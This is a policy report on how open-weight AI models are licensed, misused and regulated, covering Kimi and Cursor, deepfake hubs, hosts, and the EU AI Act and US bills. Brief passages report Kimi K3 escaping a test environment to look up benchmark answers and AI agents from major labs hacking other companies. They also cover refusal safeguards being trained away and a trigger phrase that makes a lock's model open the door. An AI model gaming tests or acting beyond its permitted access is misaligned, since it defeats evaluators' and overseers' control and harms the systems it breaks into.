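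A model's behaviour can also reveal its origin. In 2024, a student team in the United States released Llama3-V, a model that could read images. The Chinese developers of another model, MiniCPM, showed that both models made the same mistakes. Llama3-V could also read characters from ancient bamboo slips, a skill MiniCPM had learned from unpublished data. The students apologised and withdrew their model.

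### Moonshot's stricter terms for Kimi K3

Moonshot AI changed its licence four months after the dispute with Cursor. The new licence, published with Kimi K3 in July 2026, keeps the naming rule but adds an exemption for products that get the model through "certified inference partners".

The Kimi K3 licence also requires a company that sells access to the model to have a separate agreement with Moonshot if the company and its affiliates have taken more than $20 million in revenue over any 12 months. A large hosting company would therefore need an agreement. The rule doesn't cover finished products that merely contain the model, so a programming editor like Cursor could use Kimi K3 without one.

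Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. When the weights came out, Willison (2026) found seven companies already offering Kimi K3 through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to model hosts. Most charged Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Their agreements with Moonshot may have kept prices up, but they may also have had little room to charge less, because the model has 2.8 trillion weights and is expensive to run.

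This rule should be easier to enforce than most because hosts advertise the models they offer. A large host also has lawyers and a business relationship to protect, so it may agree to comply even if Moonshot's copyright claim is weak.

### How often users keep the original terms

Most breaches attract much less attention than Cursor's. A group at Queen's University in Canada has measured what happens to licences as people build on models from Hugging Face.

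People who publish models often don't meet even the simple conditions of permissive licences. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked 4,077 models labelled with the permissive licences MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD. Of these, 95.8% lacked the licence text, and only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. Among 16,408 GitHub applications with the same kinds of licence, 74.2% had both, so programmers evidently know how to include a licence.

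When a model did have complete notices, only 5.75% of the applications that used it kept them. Jewitt and colleagues warn that reuse without the required notices may fall outside the licence and expose users to lawsuits. That risk seems small for most of these models, because a publisher who chose the label "MIT" and left out the licence text would look unreasonable suing someone who relied on the label.

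Developers also drop restrictive terms when they reuse models. An earlier study by Jewitt, Li and colleagues, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), examined 362,424 links between models and the GitHub projects that used them, and classified 35.5% as licence conflicts. In 84.9% of those conflicts, the model had an AI-specific licence, such as Llama's or OpenRAIL, and the project had a permissive one.

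The result depends on what counts as a conflict. The rate was 3.2% under the European Union's table of compatible licences and 1.1% under another research group's table. Jewitt and colleagues argue that those tables are too lenient because they lack rules for AI-specific licences. But their own higher figure probably overstates the number of breaches, because many applications contain only the model's name and download the weights when someone runs the application. If such an application uses Llama and has an MIT licence, the MIT licence covers the programmer's own code, and Llama's terms still apply to whoever downloads Llama. The programmer may not have broken Llama's licence, despite failing to warn users about its terms.

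A larger problem is that later users don't learn about the restrictions. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed 232,270 chains, each running from a data set to a model trained on it and then to an application. Where every licence was known, AI-specific licences survived only 4.2% of the steps from model to application, compared with 39.0% for copyleft licences. StarCoder, a programming model, has an OpenRAIL licence that forbids certain uses, but 314 of the 321 applications with a known licence dropped that type of licence.

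Copyleft probably does better because programmers have decades of experience with it and tools that warn them about conflicts. Developers have nothing similar when they bring a model from Hugging Face into a GitHub project. The study covers mostly popular models whose publishers declared their training data. Publishers do this for only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face, so the rates for other models could be higher or lower.

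Changed licence labels are more serious on derivative models, because a fine-tuned Llama contains an altered copy of Meta's weights. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced the ancestry of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Labels tended to move from restrictive licences towards permissive or copyleft ones, sometimes contrary to the original terms. For example, models with a Llama 3 licence tended to be ancestors of models labelled Apache 2.0. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for open source outweighs the pressure to comply. Carelessness may also explain some of the changes, since the label is a tag that the publisher fills in.

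### Forbidden uses

Some developers make their own restrictions hard to enforce. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the 500 models that Chae and colleagues examined, and most of the Qwen models had the Apache 2.0 licence. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen on its website, but neither the licence nor the model pages refers to it. Apache 2.0 gives users broad permission, so Alibaba would have trouble arguing that a separate web page takes some of it away.

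Licences with clearer terms can still be hard to enforce. In 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had used an early Llama model to build a tool for military intelligence. Meta's terms forbade military use, as the company pointed out, but it had no technical means of stopping the researchers, and a lawsuit would have had little chance of success.

Hosts can do more, at least about copies on their own sites. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* describes how Hugging Face staff cited the licence of the underlying project when they removed two models related to China's leader, Xi Jinping, in 2022 and 2023. A licence can give a host a reason to act even if the developer never goes to court, although hosts also have their own content rules.

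Chae and colleagues propose a version of Apache 2.0 for models that would incorporate a use policy and replace the copyright notice with a model card. They would also ask people to acknowledge the terms before downloading and let hosts penalise repeated misuse. Putting the policy in the licence would fix the contradiction in Qwen's terms, and the acknowledgement would make the contract easier to enforce against the person who gave it. The contract wouldn't bind someone who gets a copy elsewhere, though, and developers who chose Apache 2.0 because it has so few conditions have little reason to switch.

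### Could copyleft work for models?

A few publishers put copyleft licences on models. The 2025 study by Jewitt and colleagues found them on 0.6% of the models whose licence tags it sorted. But these licences were written for programs, and their most important terms are hard to apply to weights.

If Moonshot had released Kimi K2.5 under the GPL, Cursor could still have kept Composer 2's weights private, because the GPL requires sharing source code only when someone distributes a program, and Cursor runs the model on servers. A licence modelled on the AGPL, which also covers online services, could have required Cursor to offer the weights to its customers. But Cursor says that about three quarters of the computing behind Composer 2 went into its own training, so it would probably have chosen another base model rather than give that work away.

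The licence would also have to define what a company must share. If the duty covered only the weights, users could fine-tune the improved model but would learn little about how the company made it. If it covered the training data too, many companies couldn't comply because they have no right to publish all of it. It is also unclear which models should count as derivatives. A developer can train a new model on Kimi's answers without copying any of Kimi's weights, and Chae and colleagues list this among the cases that software licences don't handle well.

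Grant Shanklin and colleagues proposed a different approach in 2025, the Contextual Copyleft AI licence. Programmers would put the licence on their code, and a developer who trained a model on that code would have to make the model open too. This avoids the doubt about whether copyright covers weights, because people do own copyright in code they write. But developers could ignore the licence if courts decide that training on code is fair use, which needs no permission. An American judge ruled in 2025, in Bartz v. Anthropic, that training on books was fair use.

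### Where the software pattern holds

Developers have enforced attribution unevenly and mostly out of court, and have hardly enforced use restrictions, roughly as the software record suggested they would. The dispute over Composer 2 ended with public statements and no lawsuit, and developers probably never contact the makers of most applications that drop a model's notice. No developer appears to have won a court order against a forbidden use of released weights.

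The prediction left out commercial terms. Large companies seem to take rules about hosting and user numbers more seriously than rules about notices or harmful uses, much as cloud companies respected the stricter licences on Elasticsearch and Redis. A host that ignores Moonshot's terms risks a dispute with a supplier whose next model it may want to sell, while an anonymous fraudster has no business relationship to protect.

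Weights also have no equivalent of the Software Freedom Conservancy, which has spent years pursuing licence breaches on behalf of users. Such a group would often be unable to inspect the model behind a product, and might find that nobody owned the weights. Under most current licences, winning a case would get users a notice or a name on a screen, whereas the Conservancy hopes to get source code that television owners can use.

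## Who acts when released weights are used for harm?

Developers of free software have mostly left other people to deal with misuse. Metasploit, a free toolkit for breaking into computers, is a standard tool for companies that test their clients' security, and criminals use it too. Nobody expects its maintainers to tell the two groups apart. If a thief uses Metasploit to rob a company, the police look for the thief, and the maintainers keep developing the software.

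Richard Stallman, founder of the Free Software Foundation, defends this arrangement in *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*. He argues that a licence condition against fraud would add nothing, because fraud is already a crime. A condition against torture would fail, because governments that practise it would ignore the licence and their courts would dismiss the developer's lawsuit. He compares use restrictions to selling pens with conditions on what the buyer may write. But he points out that developers choose which features to build, and needn't build any that suit purposes they dislike. With weights, the choice of what to build matters more than anything a developer can do later.

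### What software hosts forbid

Sites that host free software do limited policing. GitHub bans people from using the site in direct support of an attack, for example to deliver malicious programs or to control hijacked computers. It allows code that can serve both research and crime, such as working demonstrations of a security flaw, and assumes that whoever posts it means well. If attackers abuse such code very widely, GitHub may restrict access to it, usually by requiring a login. GitHub removes code only as a last resort, and the owner can appeal.

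GitHub clarified its rules in 2021 after a dispute that March. Hackers, many of them linked to the Chinese state, were breaking into Microsoft's Exchange email servers through flaws that Microsoft had just fixed. Security researcher Nguyen Jang posted code on GitHub that showed how to exploit the flaws, and GitHub, which Microsoft owns, took it down. GitHub said it did so because attackers were actively using the flaw, according to CyberScoop's *GitHub removes researcher’s Exchange Server exploit, sparking industry debate*. Jang said the code would prompt organisations to install the fixes. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, made a similar argument, but other analysts replied that some small organisations couldn't install the fixes quickly.

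The removal probably had little practical effect, since the code remained available on GitLab, a competing site, according to Vumetric's *Microsoft's GitHub under fire after disappearing proof-of-concept exploit* (2021). It also looked bad, because GitHub was protecting its owner's product. After a month of public consultation, GitHub announced changes meant to welcome such research in *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021).

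GitHub's *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024) applied the same thinking to deepfakes, realistic fake pictures or recordings of real people. It proposed to ban projects designed to make sexual images of people without their consent, but still allow code with legitimate uses. According to the National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *An Ecosystem of Exploitation*, the rule took effect in May 2024 and GitHub removed some projects, but the campaign group still finds abusive material that originates on GitHub.

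### What each party can see and stop

More kinds of company can intervene when released weights are used for harm than when ordinary code is, because large models are expensive to run and many people use them on somebody else's servers.

| Who | What they can see | What they can stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer, before release | The training data and test results | The release itself, or the learning of a dangerous skill |
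| Developer, after release | Use of its own hosted service | Accounts on that service |
| Model hub | Files, descriptions and download counts | Downloads from its own site |
| Company that runs the model for customers | Prompts and outputs, unless it has promised not to look | Single requests, or whole accounts |
| Payment company | Which businesses it serves | Card payments to a hub or host |

None of them can see what someone does with a private copy.

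### Removing hacking skills before release

While training Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at breaking into software. The company traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in the later stage of training, when a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

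Moonshot measured the effect of the cuts by comparing the model with a version trained without them. Each test task gave the model the source code of a real program, such as the Linux kernel, and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. The model had three attempts to make the program run code that the model chose. The scores below come from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

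| Model | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they undid only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3, released three months earlier.

Moonshot aims to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to a statement quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It doesn't claim to have made K3.1 Pro harmless. The company says the model is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. The release is easy to defend by that standard, since even DeepSeek's open model, V4.1-Flash, scored higher. That also limits what Moonshot achieved, because an attacker who finds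 K3.1 Pro lacking can download V4.1-Flash instead.

Withholding training material seems to work better for some subjects than others. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which it greatly reduced what models knew about dangerous biology, but also a study that found it ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss. One of the successful teams filtered its data using less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, but also threw out many harmless documents. Hacking is probably one of the harder subjects to withhold, because finding a security hole takes much the same knowledge as repairing one, whereas a model can write good software without having read any virology.

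Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but this doesn't always work even on an unaltered model. When American and British government institutes tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or carry out attacks, according to results published by NIST, the US standards agency. After release, users can train away a model's refusals, and Casper and colleagues report that people have already shared thousands of text models altered this way. Teaching a model a skill it never learned is usually more work than removing its refusals.

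### What model hubs have done

A hub can put a warning on a model's page, make people apply for access, or remove the files. Hugging Face described these powers to the US government in 2024 and compared models designed for harassment or non-consensual sexual images to malware. Its rules apply to the models themselves, since it can't track the files after people download them.

An early case came in June 2022. Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, fine-tuned an open model on several years of posts from a 4chan message board notorious for racism. He used the resulting model, GPT-4chan, to run bots that posted thousands of messages on the same board, and he put the weights on Hugging Face. Hugging Face first left the files up with a warning and disabled the demo on the model's page. After researchers protested, it blocked downloads. By then people had reportedly downloaded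 the model more than a thousand times.

GPT-4chan was easy to notice because Kilcher had published a video about it. Deepfake models are much harder to police because there are so many of them. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted almost 35,000 downloadable models for making pictures of particular people, most of them on Civitai, a hub for image-generating models. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. The subjects ranged from film stars to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Of the about 2,000 models the researchers examined more closely, 96% depicted women.

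Hawkins and colleagues chose not to generate any images, for ethical reasons, so they judged each model's purpose from its name, tags and description. Some of the models may have had innocent uses, but the count leaves out everything people shared privately, and anyone who downloads one of these models can make any number of pictures with it.

### Payment companies and the re-uploaded models

Before May 2025, Civitai banned sexually explicit pictures of real people but hosted models that could make them. That month, payment companies that didn't want to be associated with such material pressured the site. Civitai then banned all models of real people and deleted at least 50,000, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, which takes the figure from Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich.

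The payment companies knew far less about the models than Civitai did, but they had power over the site because it needed them to process its customers' payments. The developers of Stable Diffusion and Flux, the image generators that people had adapted, had no such power over it. Payment companies are a crude substitute for a regulator, though, because they aren't accountable to anyone for what they choose to stop, and a business that fears losing them may remove too much. In July 2025, the game shop Itch.io responded to similar pressure by hiding all its adult games from search, including many that broke no rule.

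Civitai gave its users some warning, and they organised on Discord to save the models. By July, 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, under names such as "Test model" that hid their purpose. Civitai had identified every file by a digital fingerprint, which is the same for any exact copy whatever its name, so Hugging Face could have used a list of the fingerprints to find the copies. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that the models were still up more than a week after the first article.

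Hugging Face didn't answer 404 Media's questions. Its rules banned sexual content made without consent, but didn't explicitly ban models of real people. One reason not to ban all such models is that people might want some for satire, such as the two re-uploaded models of Vladimir Putin. A rule like GitHub's, which depends on what a project is designed for, is also hard to apply when the uploader has hidden the purpose.

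The deletions probably still did some good. The copies that 404 Media found amount to about a tenth of what Civitai removed, though the real number may be higher. They are also harder to find than models on a site with a "Celebrity" tag. A hub can make a model less convenient to get, even though it can't take it away from people who already have it.

### Companies that run models for other people

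A company that runs a model on its own servers can block a single harmful request, but a hub can't do this for files people have downloaded. Hugging Face can also block requests to the Spaces it hosts, which are small applications that people use in a browser without downloading anything. It seems to have done little to stop image-editing Spaces from producing sexual deepfakes. In *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), the European non-profit AI Forensics reports a test of nine leading ones, in which seven returned an undressed version of a woman's picture after one plainly worded request. In August 2026 AI Forensics added that it had built a prototype that finds such Spaces automatically. If a small non-profit can do that, the main obstacle for Hugging Face is unlikely to be technical.

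Monitoring is harder for language models. Hugging Face told the US government that people can easily get round a host's filters, and that mistaken blocks can shut out honest researchers. Several companies often host the same open-weight model, so someone banned by one can open an account with another. Some hosts also attract customers by promising not to store their prompts.

Private copies escape all of this, but fewer people can run one as models get larger. Stable Diffusion runs on a good home computer, so a person making deepfakes with it doesn't need a host. K3.1 Pro is built on the same base as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. Even at four bits each, those weights take up about 1,400 gigabytes, far more memory than a home computer has. Most people who wanted to use K3.1 Pro for hacking would need a hosting company or rented chips, though governments and rich criminal groups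 can buy their own chips. The owner of rented chips knows who is paying for them but usually can't see what the customer runs on them.

### Do many eyes make open models safer?

The programmer Eric Raymond wrote in the 1990s that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", meaning that if enough people can read a program, somebody will find each fault and know how to fix it. Mark Zuckerberg has used a similar argument to suggest that open models may be safer than closed ones. Nobel and colleagues think the comparison partly holds, because anyone can probe an open model for weaknesses and publish the results for other developers to learn from, even without the training data needed to trace a fault to its cause.

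Outsiders have learned useful things from open models. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 let independent safety researchers experiment on a model nearly as good as the best closed ones. The government tests of Kimi K3 showed that its safeguards were weak and that it was well behind the best closed models at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got through 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. Constantin adds that K3 drew scrutiny in August 2026 for escaping from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

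But government institutes can often test closed models too, by agreement with the developer. Open weights matter most to university groups and small firms that have no such agreement.

Most open models also get very little of this attention. Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues examined 456,545 usable models that were on Hugging Face in June 2024 in *Responsible AI in the OSS*. Developers had documented some kind of evaluation for 15.9% of them and risks for only 2.2%. Among 789 models on a popular leaderboard, the better performers were less likely to come with a description of their risks. These figures cover what developers wrote about their own models, so they don't directly measure outside scrutiny. But most models also get no comments, which suggests that few outsiders look at them closely, though prominent models like Kimi K3 are exceptions.

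A more basic problem is that people who misuse a model don't see its weak safeguards as a bug. When somebody finds a security hole in PHP, website owners want the repair because the hole endangers them. Someone who uses a model to make deepfakes is in no danger from its weak safeguards and has no reason to switch to a safer version. Having many people inspect a model can therefore help a lot with hidden faults that harm its own users, but much less with deliberate misuse.

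The strongest evidence for the opposing claim, that nobody can withdraw a dangerous model, comes from models used to make sexual images. One example is the copies that moved from Civitai to Hugging Face. Casper and colleagues also report that altered open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

The evidence on hacking so far comes mostly from tests of what open models can do, and there is less evidence of how much harm criminals have done with them. Closed models can also be misused. Hugging Face argued in 2024 that even a controlled model can pose a greater risk than an open one if it reaches far more people. That may be true, but the owner of a closed model can still correct a mistake after discovering it.

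Open models can also help defenders. Moonshot says they let more organisations check their own software, including old programs that rarely get a security review. This benefit is most plausible for organisations that can't send their code to another company. For others, restricted access to a closed model may be enough. OpenAI gave PHP's maintainers such access, but this kind of help depends on the company choosing to offer it.

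Whether the irreversibility of releasing a model is acceptable depends largely on whether potential victims can prepare. If an open model is no better at hacking than closed ones that defenders have had for months, the defenders have had a chance to find the same flaws first. Three months is a short head start, though, since PHP took ten weeks to publish a fix after researchers showed a working attack. Women depicted in deepfakes have no equivalent of a fix, so a delay does little for them. The case for holding back or filtering a model before release is therefore stronger for image generators than for programming models that trail the closed ones.

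Outside scrutiny can be more effective against misuse before the weights are public. Casper and colleagues discuss staged releases, in which a developer offers limited access and watches for unexpected uses before deciding whether to publish the weights. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro in its own apps and API on 23 October, and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. In the meantime, outsiders could test the model while the company could still change it or withhold the weights. Less than two weeks is probably too short for a thorough test, but a longer interval would cost Moonshot little, since customers could already pay to use the model.

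## What duties do governments put on releasers, modifiers and hosts?

Free-software licences usually disclaim any warranty, and for decades their developers had almost no legal duty to keep the programs secure. In 2024 the European Union gave some of them such duties through the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for software and connected devices on the EU market. A separate EU law, the AI Act, covers AI models. Lawmakers in the United States, Britain and China have taken other approaches.

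### Stewards of free software

A company that sells a product covered by the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has to deal with the product's vulnerabilities for as long as people are likely to use it, normally at least five years, according to the law firm Orrick's guide *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Those rules mostly don't cover free software that nobody makes money from. That would have left out the organisations behind many widely used programs, so lawmakers created a role for them with lighter duties, called the open-source software steward.

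The European Union's text defines a steward as a legal entity, other than the manufacturer, that gives sustained support to particular free software intended for commercial use and keeps the project viable. The PHP Foundation probably qualifies, since it pays developers and runs a security team. Lasse Collin wouldn't have qualified when he maintained XZ Utils alone, because an individual can't be a steward. A company that offers free and paid versions of the same program can be the steward of one and the manufacturer of the other. Many projects will have no steward, and OpenSSF's *OSS and the CRA* (2025) tells maintainers that nobody becomes one by default.

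The European Commission says stewards must adopt a policy for secure development and for handling vulnerabilities, and cooperate with the authorities. They must also report severe incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are exploiting. The Act's reporting rules took effect on 11 September 2026, and most of its other rules will apply from 11 December 2027. Authorities can't fine stewards for breaking the rules, so compliance will depend largely on goodwill.

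The Act may help maintenance more through the duties it puts on companies that use free software. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a free component such as XZ will have to tell the maintainers, fix the problem in its own product and, where appropriate, share the fix, rather than leave every repair to an unpaid volunteer.

### Whether weights can have a steward

No organisation appears to be the steward of a model's weights, and the Act's definitions make it doubtful that one could be. The Act defines software as the part of a system that "consists of computer code", and free software as software with openly shared source code. But weights are not source code, as *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) points out, and people still disagree about how open-source licensing applies to them. A lawyer could reply that weights are part of a program that can't work without them. Orrick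 reports that the Commission's July 2026 guidance on the Act left the overlap with the AI Act for possible later guidance.

The role of steward fits the software that runs the weights much better. The PyTorch Foundation hosts vLLM, and Hugging Face employs the main developers of llama.cpp, so either could well be a steward. Hugging Face doesn't take on such duties just by storing other people's models, because hosting files on an open repository doesn't in itself count as putting them on the market.

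A company that sells a product with weights inside it has wider duties. Suppose attackers discover a phrase that makes the language model in a smart lock open the door. The lock's manufacturer would have to deal with this even if the model's developer had moved on to newer models. However, the manufacturer could do so by filtering out the phrase, which would make the lock safe again without improving the weights for anyone else.

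### What the AI Act asks of open releases

The AI Act has rules for general-purpose AI models. As a rough guide, the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes these as models that can generate language, images or video and took more than 10²³ operations to train. The duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name, wherever that company is based. Offering a model as a free download counts as putting it on the market.

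Open releases escape some of the duties unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk:

| Duty | Closed model | Open model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
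| Have a policy for respecting copyright | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | No | No | Yes |

To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The licence must let people use, change and share the model, and the developer can't charge for it. MIT and Apache 2.0 meet the licence condition. Llama's licence probably doesn't, because it excludes some large companies and forbids certain uses. Kimi K3's probably doesn't either, because large hosts need a separate agreement with Moonshot.

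Some publishers may wrongly think they are exempt from the AI Act. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), a study of how people refer to the law on Hugging Face, warns that putting a model on the site isn't enough to qualify for an exemption. Publishers who mention the Act often write a couple of sentences claiming to comply or passing responsibility to users, without explaining how anyone complies.

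The Commission presumes systemic risk when a model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, and it can also designate smaller models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro must be very close to that threshold. By the usual rule of thumb, its pretraining took 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Later training also counts, and it would only have to add about 3% to take the model over the threshold. If it did, DeepSeek could still argue that the model lacks the capabilities that make the most advanced models risky, and the Commission would decide.

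There is good reason not to excuse such models. Openness can replace some paperwork, because anyone building on an open model can examine its architecture and test it. But publishing the weights doesn't reveal whether a model could help someone attack a power station, and the developer can't recall them if it could. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models therefore encourages developers to focus on safeguards before release and on warning later users.

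Below the threshold, nothing in the list requires a developer to repair a model after publishing it.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who alters a general-purpose model becomes its provider if the alteration takes more than a third of the computing that went into the original. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

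Take a model with 40 billion active weights that took 10²⁵ operations to train. Fine-tuning it on 1 billion tokens takes

6 × (40 × 10⁹) × 10⁹ = 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations.

A third of the original model's training compute is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly 14,000 times as many as the fine-tuning used. The fine-tuner would need about 14 trillion tokens to reach it, as many as some developers use to pretrain a model.

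Cursor's Composer 2 is one of the few known products that would meet the test. Cursor's staff said only a quarter of the total computing came from the base model, Kimi K2.5. Cursor's own training would then have used three times as much computing as the base model, which is nine times what the test requires. Cursor keeps the weights private, so it couldn't use the exemption for open models.

Cursor's model might even count as one with systemic risk. Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active weights, and Moonshot trained it on a total of roughly 30 trillion tokens, which takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. If Cursor added three times as much, the total would be about 2.4 × 10²⁵, well above the threshold. But the staff's figure was approximate, and companies may count computing differently, particularly when a model generates its own training data.

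Most modifiers that pass the test only have to document their own changes and any new training data, not the whole model.

Many developers don't disclose how much computing they used, so the Commission has fallback thresholds. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) puts them at a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ if it doesn't. A modifier's duties can therefore depend on whether the original developer disclosed its computing. For example, the continued pretraining that turned DeepSeek-V3 into V3.1 took about 1.9 × 10²³ operations. That is well short of a third of V3's computing, so another company doing the same work would not have taken on new duties. But if DeepSeek had kept V3's figures secret, the work would have been nearly six times the fallback threshold, and the company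 would have had new duties.

A more serious weakness is that the amount of computing power used in training is a poor measure of danger. Training a model to stop refusing requests takes so little that it falls far below the threshold, but a company that uses a lot of computing power to improve a model's Finnish may exceed the threshold.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Models on the market before August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, have until August 2027 to comply.

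The AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for these rules, sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by the lawyer Andreas Mätzler, reports that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. By October the office was also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked other companies, though lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered those incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was still questioning both companies in late November.

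Those investigations concern companies that can change or switch off the models they run. Moonshot could obey an order to withdraw Kimi K3 from the EU by taking down its page, but every European with a copy could keep using it. A fine would still hurt a developer that sells access in Europe. Collecting a fine from a developer with no European business would be much harder, and developers of open models without systemic risk don't even need a representative in the EU.

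Companies may also have to compensate people injured by defective products. New EU liability rules cover software put on the market after 9 December 2026. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) explains that the rules exempt free software supplied outside commercial activity but apply when a company distributes an open-weight model as part of a commercial offering. A victim could therefore have a claim against a European business that sells a product built on the weights, even if the victim cannot pursue the developer.

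### Proposals in Washington

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreigner use two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide. The government later lifted the restriction. Such an order could not have switched off weights that people had already downloaded. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) recounts this episode and argues that export controls can reduce the risks of open models only if they apply at the right points.

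American export rules generally don't cover software and technology that anyone can obtain. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced controls on the weights of advanced closed models, but left out published weights. In May 2025 the Trump administration dropped those controls.

Several members of Congress want the government to have stronger powers over AI models in general. In July 2026, after OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, House members introduced a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Senate negotiators later drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). For open weights, a power to block would matter most before release. California's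 existing disclosure law mainly covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about ten times as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining took (Chae and colleagues describe the law).

Other proposals single out Chinese models. Senator Josh Hawley's bill of January 2025 would have banned imports of Chinese AI technology, which could have made downloading DeepSeek's weights illegal. More recent bills are narrower. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes two that had not become law by mid-October:

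- **The China FIREWALL Act**, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota, would stop federal agencies from using or buying Chinese models, and software built on them.
- **Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill** would keep models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and other Chinese companies out of the Defense Department. It also covers models substantially derived from them by fine-tuning, compression, merging or training on their outputs.

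Under the first bill, Cursor couldn't sell agencies a product that runs on Composer 2. The second would be hard to apply to obscure models, because people who publish derivatives often omit or change the information about which model they started from, so the Defense Department would depend heavily on what its suppliers disclosed. Zhou suggests that companies serving federal agencies, defence contractors or regulated industries may rely less on Chinese models, so even a narrow rule could have a wider effect.

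Supporters of restrictions fear dependence on China as well as misuse. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compared Chinese models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Removing it later took years and cost taxpayers billions of dollars. The report also found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. Its recommendations start with building an American alternative. A bill that advanced in the House in September would also promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

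Opponents of restrictions give different reasons. David Sacks, an adviser to Donald Trump on AI, has suggested that companies' own defences against copying could reduce the need for government action on open models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restricting access to weights could undermine safety, and that governments would do better to control chips, which nobody can copy over the internet. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask whether anyone could implement a ban on open weights. A ban would probably work on cloud companies and on Hugging Face, which is American, but people could still share files privately or download them from a Chinese site.

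### The encryption precedent

The United States has tried to control the spread of software before. In the early 1990s, its export rules treated strong encryption as a weapon. Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years, then dropped the case without charging him. During the investigation, MIT Press printed PGP's source code as a book, because the government didn't apply the export controls to books.

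Companies that obeyed the export rules sold foreigners weaker products. Netscape's export browser used 40-bit keys, and in 1995 a French researcher took eight days to break one with spare computers. In 2015, some websites still accepted export-grade encryption, and researchers showed that attackers could trick modern browsers into using it.

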